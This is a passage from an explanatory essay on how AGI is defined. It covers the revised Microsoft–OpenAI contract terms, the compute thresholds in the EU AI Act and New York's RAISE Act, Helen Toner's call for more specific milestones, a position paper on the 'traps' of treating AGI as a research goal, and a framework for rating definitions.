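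The companies changed the terms in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply. The companies changed the terms again in April 2026:

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | until AGI | no longer exclusive |
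| Use of models and products | through 2032, including models after AGI | through 2032 |
| Use of confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the October terms, OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If that revenue were $50 billion a year, each year before verification would bring Microsoft $10 billion.

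In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the revenue payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft (2026) published the same terms. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion.

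That is the natural reading, but it is an inference, since neither company's list of new terms mentions AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that the public documents don't explain why the terms changed or whether the panel still has a role. The payments and the licence for models and products now have dates. The most obvious open question is what happens to the right to use research methods, which the October terms tied to the panel and the April announcement left out.

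Interconnects had predicted that a judge or jury would eventually have to decide what AGI is. The companies avoided that by agreeing on a maximum payment and on two dates, 2030 and 2032, which a court can apply without hearing evidence about machine intelligence.

### Laws that regulate powerful models without defining AGI

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor New York's RAISE Act uses AGI as a legal category. The EU law refers to "general-purpose AI models", a similar-sounding term with a much lower standard. Such a model must show significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It doesn't have to match a person at most of them, so the models behind ordinary chatbots can qualify.

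The EU AI Act applies stricter duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users. New York's RAISE Act sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

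Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins. A common approximation for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. It would be just above the EU threshold and well below New York's.

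This rule doesn't measure ability directly. A better training method can produce an equally capable model with half the computation, and a better harness can make a model more useful without further training. But a regulator can apply the rule before anyone knows how the model will perform, and whether a developer calls its model AGI doesn't change its duties under these thresholds.

### Toner's case for more specific terms

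Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term AGI used to be useful. She compares it to a cloud that looks like a single object from far away. When AI systems could only filter spam or detect credit card fraud, "AGI" pointed clearly enough to something much more capable. Today's systems are inside the cloud, so they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

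She attributes this to uneven progress. If AI had developed evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, most definitions might have been met at about the same time. Serious people claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. One person may use the term for OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a conscious machine that works just like a brain.

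Toner recommends naming the milestone that matters for the argument. Someone worried about machines rapidly improving one another could refer to fully automated AI research. Someone worried about permanent job losses could refer to AI as adaptable as people, and someone worried about human survival could use Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI. To say that AI still has a long way to go, Toner suggests "far more capable than what we have today" or "superintelligence".

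Her milestones make it easier to see what people disagree about, though some still need work. Like every learning definition, "as adaptable as humans" leaves open questions such as which tasks count and how long the learning has to last. She admits that "superintelligence" is also a fuzzy term, but recommends it because it is still far enough from current systems to be useful. By her own argument, it will become less useful as systems get closer to it.

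### AGI as a goal for research

Researchers could agree on what AGI means and still be wrong to organise their field around it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) identify six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

Much of the trouble comes from vagueness. Using the same word makes people think they agree about goals when they don't. Vague goals also lead to poor experiments, because researchers can decide after seeing a result that it supports their claim. The paper calls another trap "generality debt", by analogy with technical debt, the extra work that hasty programming creates later. Developers promise a general tool but put off deciding what it is for, so nobody knows which conditions to test it under. The paper counts eight meanings of generality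 in machine learning, from the variety of tasks to the variety of data.

The other three traps are about values and power. Researchers may present value choices as purely technical. Money, prestige or luck may make a goal with little merit popular. Researchers may also leave out the people and disciplines that the work affects, and the enormous cost of training large models makes this worse. The paper's examples include the reported $100 billion threshold, since a definition based on profit can guide engineering decisions without reflecting what most communities need.

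A better definition would help with the first group of traps but might not help with the second. Chollet's definition is unusually exact, yet Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that his ARC tests have become another contest for high scores, with added media attention. A precise definition makes it easier to tell whether researchers have reached a goal, but it doesn't show that so many of them should be pursuing it.

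The paper recommends a variety of specific goals, chosen by a larger group of people. It concedes that a better account of AGI might avoid some of the traps, and that a unifying goal can be useful in a crisis such as climate change. If the field still wants a unifying goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is kinder than profit but much vaguer than most definitions of AGI, so it would need the specific goals alongside it.

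The argument is strongest against making AGI the main goal of the whole field. It gives a particular laboratory less reason to abandon a clearly defined version of AGI as a goal, since a field with many goals can include that one too.

### Judging a definition before applying it

Aguilera Briones would keep the competing definitions but examine each one before anybody uses it to settle a claim. His framework, DAF-AGI, published in June 2026, rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

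| Type of definition | Testable | Broad | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Economic substitution | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of capability | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Psychometric profile | high | high | partial | high | partial |
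| Skill-acquisition efficiency | high | high | partial | high | partial |

"Clear about autonomy" means that the definition states whether a system must set its own goals. A definition can get a high rating whether or not it requires this. The framework doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the differences.

The last two rows have identical ratings although their definitions measure very different things, so the ratings can't be used to choose between them. Some ratings are also debatable. Aguilera Briones rates the psychometric definition of Hendrycks and colleagues "high" for testability, although its total score can depend on the grader. He accepts that others would have to repeat his ratings before anyone could rely on them.

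A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. OpenAI's original arrangement does badly on this audit because the company wrote the definition in its charter, stood to gain from declaring that AGI had been reached, and had the power to declare it. The expert panel moved part of the certification outside the company.

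The audit is also useful for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panellists to predict when most of them will agree that AGI exists, so the forecasters also decide the outcome. In the early Metaculus question, the question's author and two experts of his choice would settle a dispute by majority vote. Both forecasts therefore rely on a vote, as the October 2025 contract did, even though their written criteria are much more detailed than the term "AGI".

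Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that import definitions from foreign companies and standards bodies. The 19 countries in one Latin American index receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI but produce about 6.6% of global economic output. He wants countries that import definitions to be able to challenge an imported threshold, certify systems for themselves and refuse later changes, though he doesn't expect each of them to write its own tests. His approach seems more practical than asking every government to settle what intelligence is.

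### Why a shared term may still help

Despite these problems, a shared term can help people prepare for a large change before they agree on its exact form. Toner grants that people use "AGI" to predict such a change, though she would rather they name the specific milestone. Aguilera Briones designed his criteria to settle claims, and accepts that a term used only for coordination can be much vaguer.

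Suppose a government needs eight years to rebuild its unemployment insurance, and its advisers expect different versions of AGI between 2028 and 2032. It should start now whichever version they mean, because taking a year to choose between them would delay the work by a year. A list of milestones could also omit the one that turns out to matter, which a broad term would still cover.

This reply is weaker when the dates are further apart. If the advisers' dates ran from 2028 to 2050, the government would need to know which version of AGI threatened jobs before deciding how much to spend and when. Even then, some early steps might be cheap enough to justify under any definition, such as collecting better data on which tasks employers are automating.

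The shared term is least useful for deciding when a plan takes effect. If the new insurance scheme paid benefits "from the arrival of AGI", workers who had lost their jobs might have to wait for a panel to agree on a definition. The government could use the term to explain why it needs the scheme but base payments on something it can measure, such as the unemployment rate.
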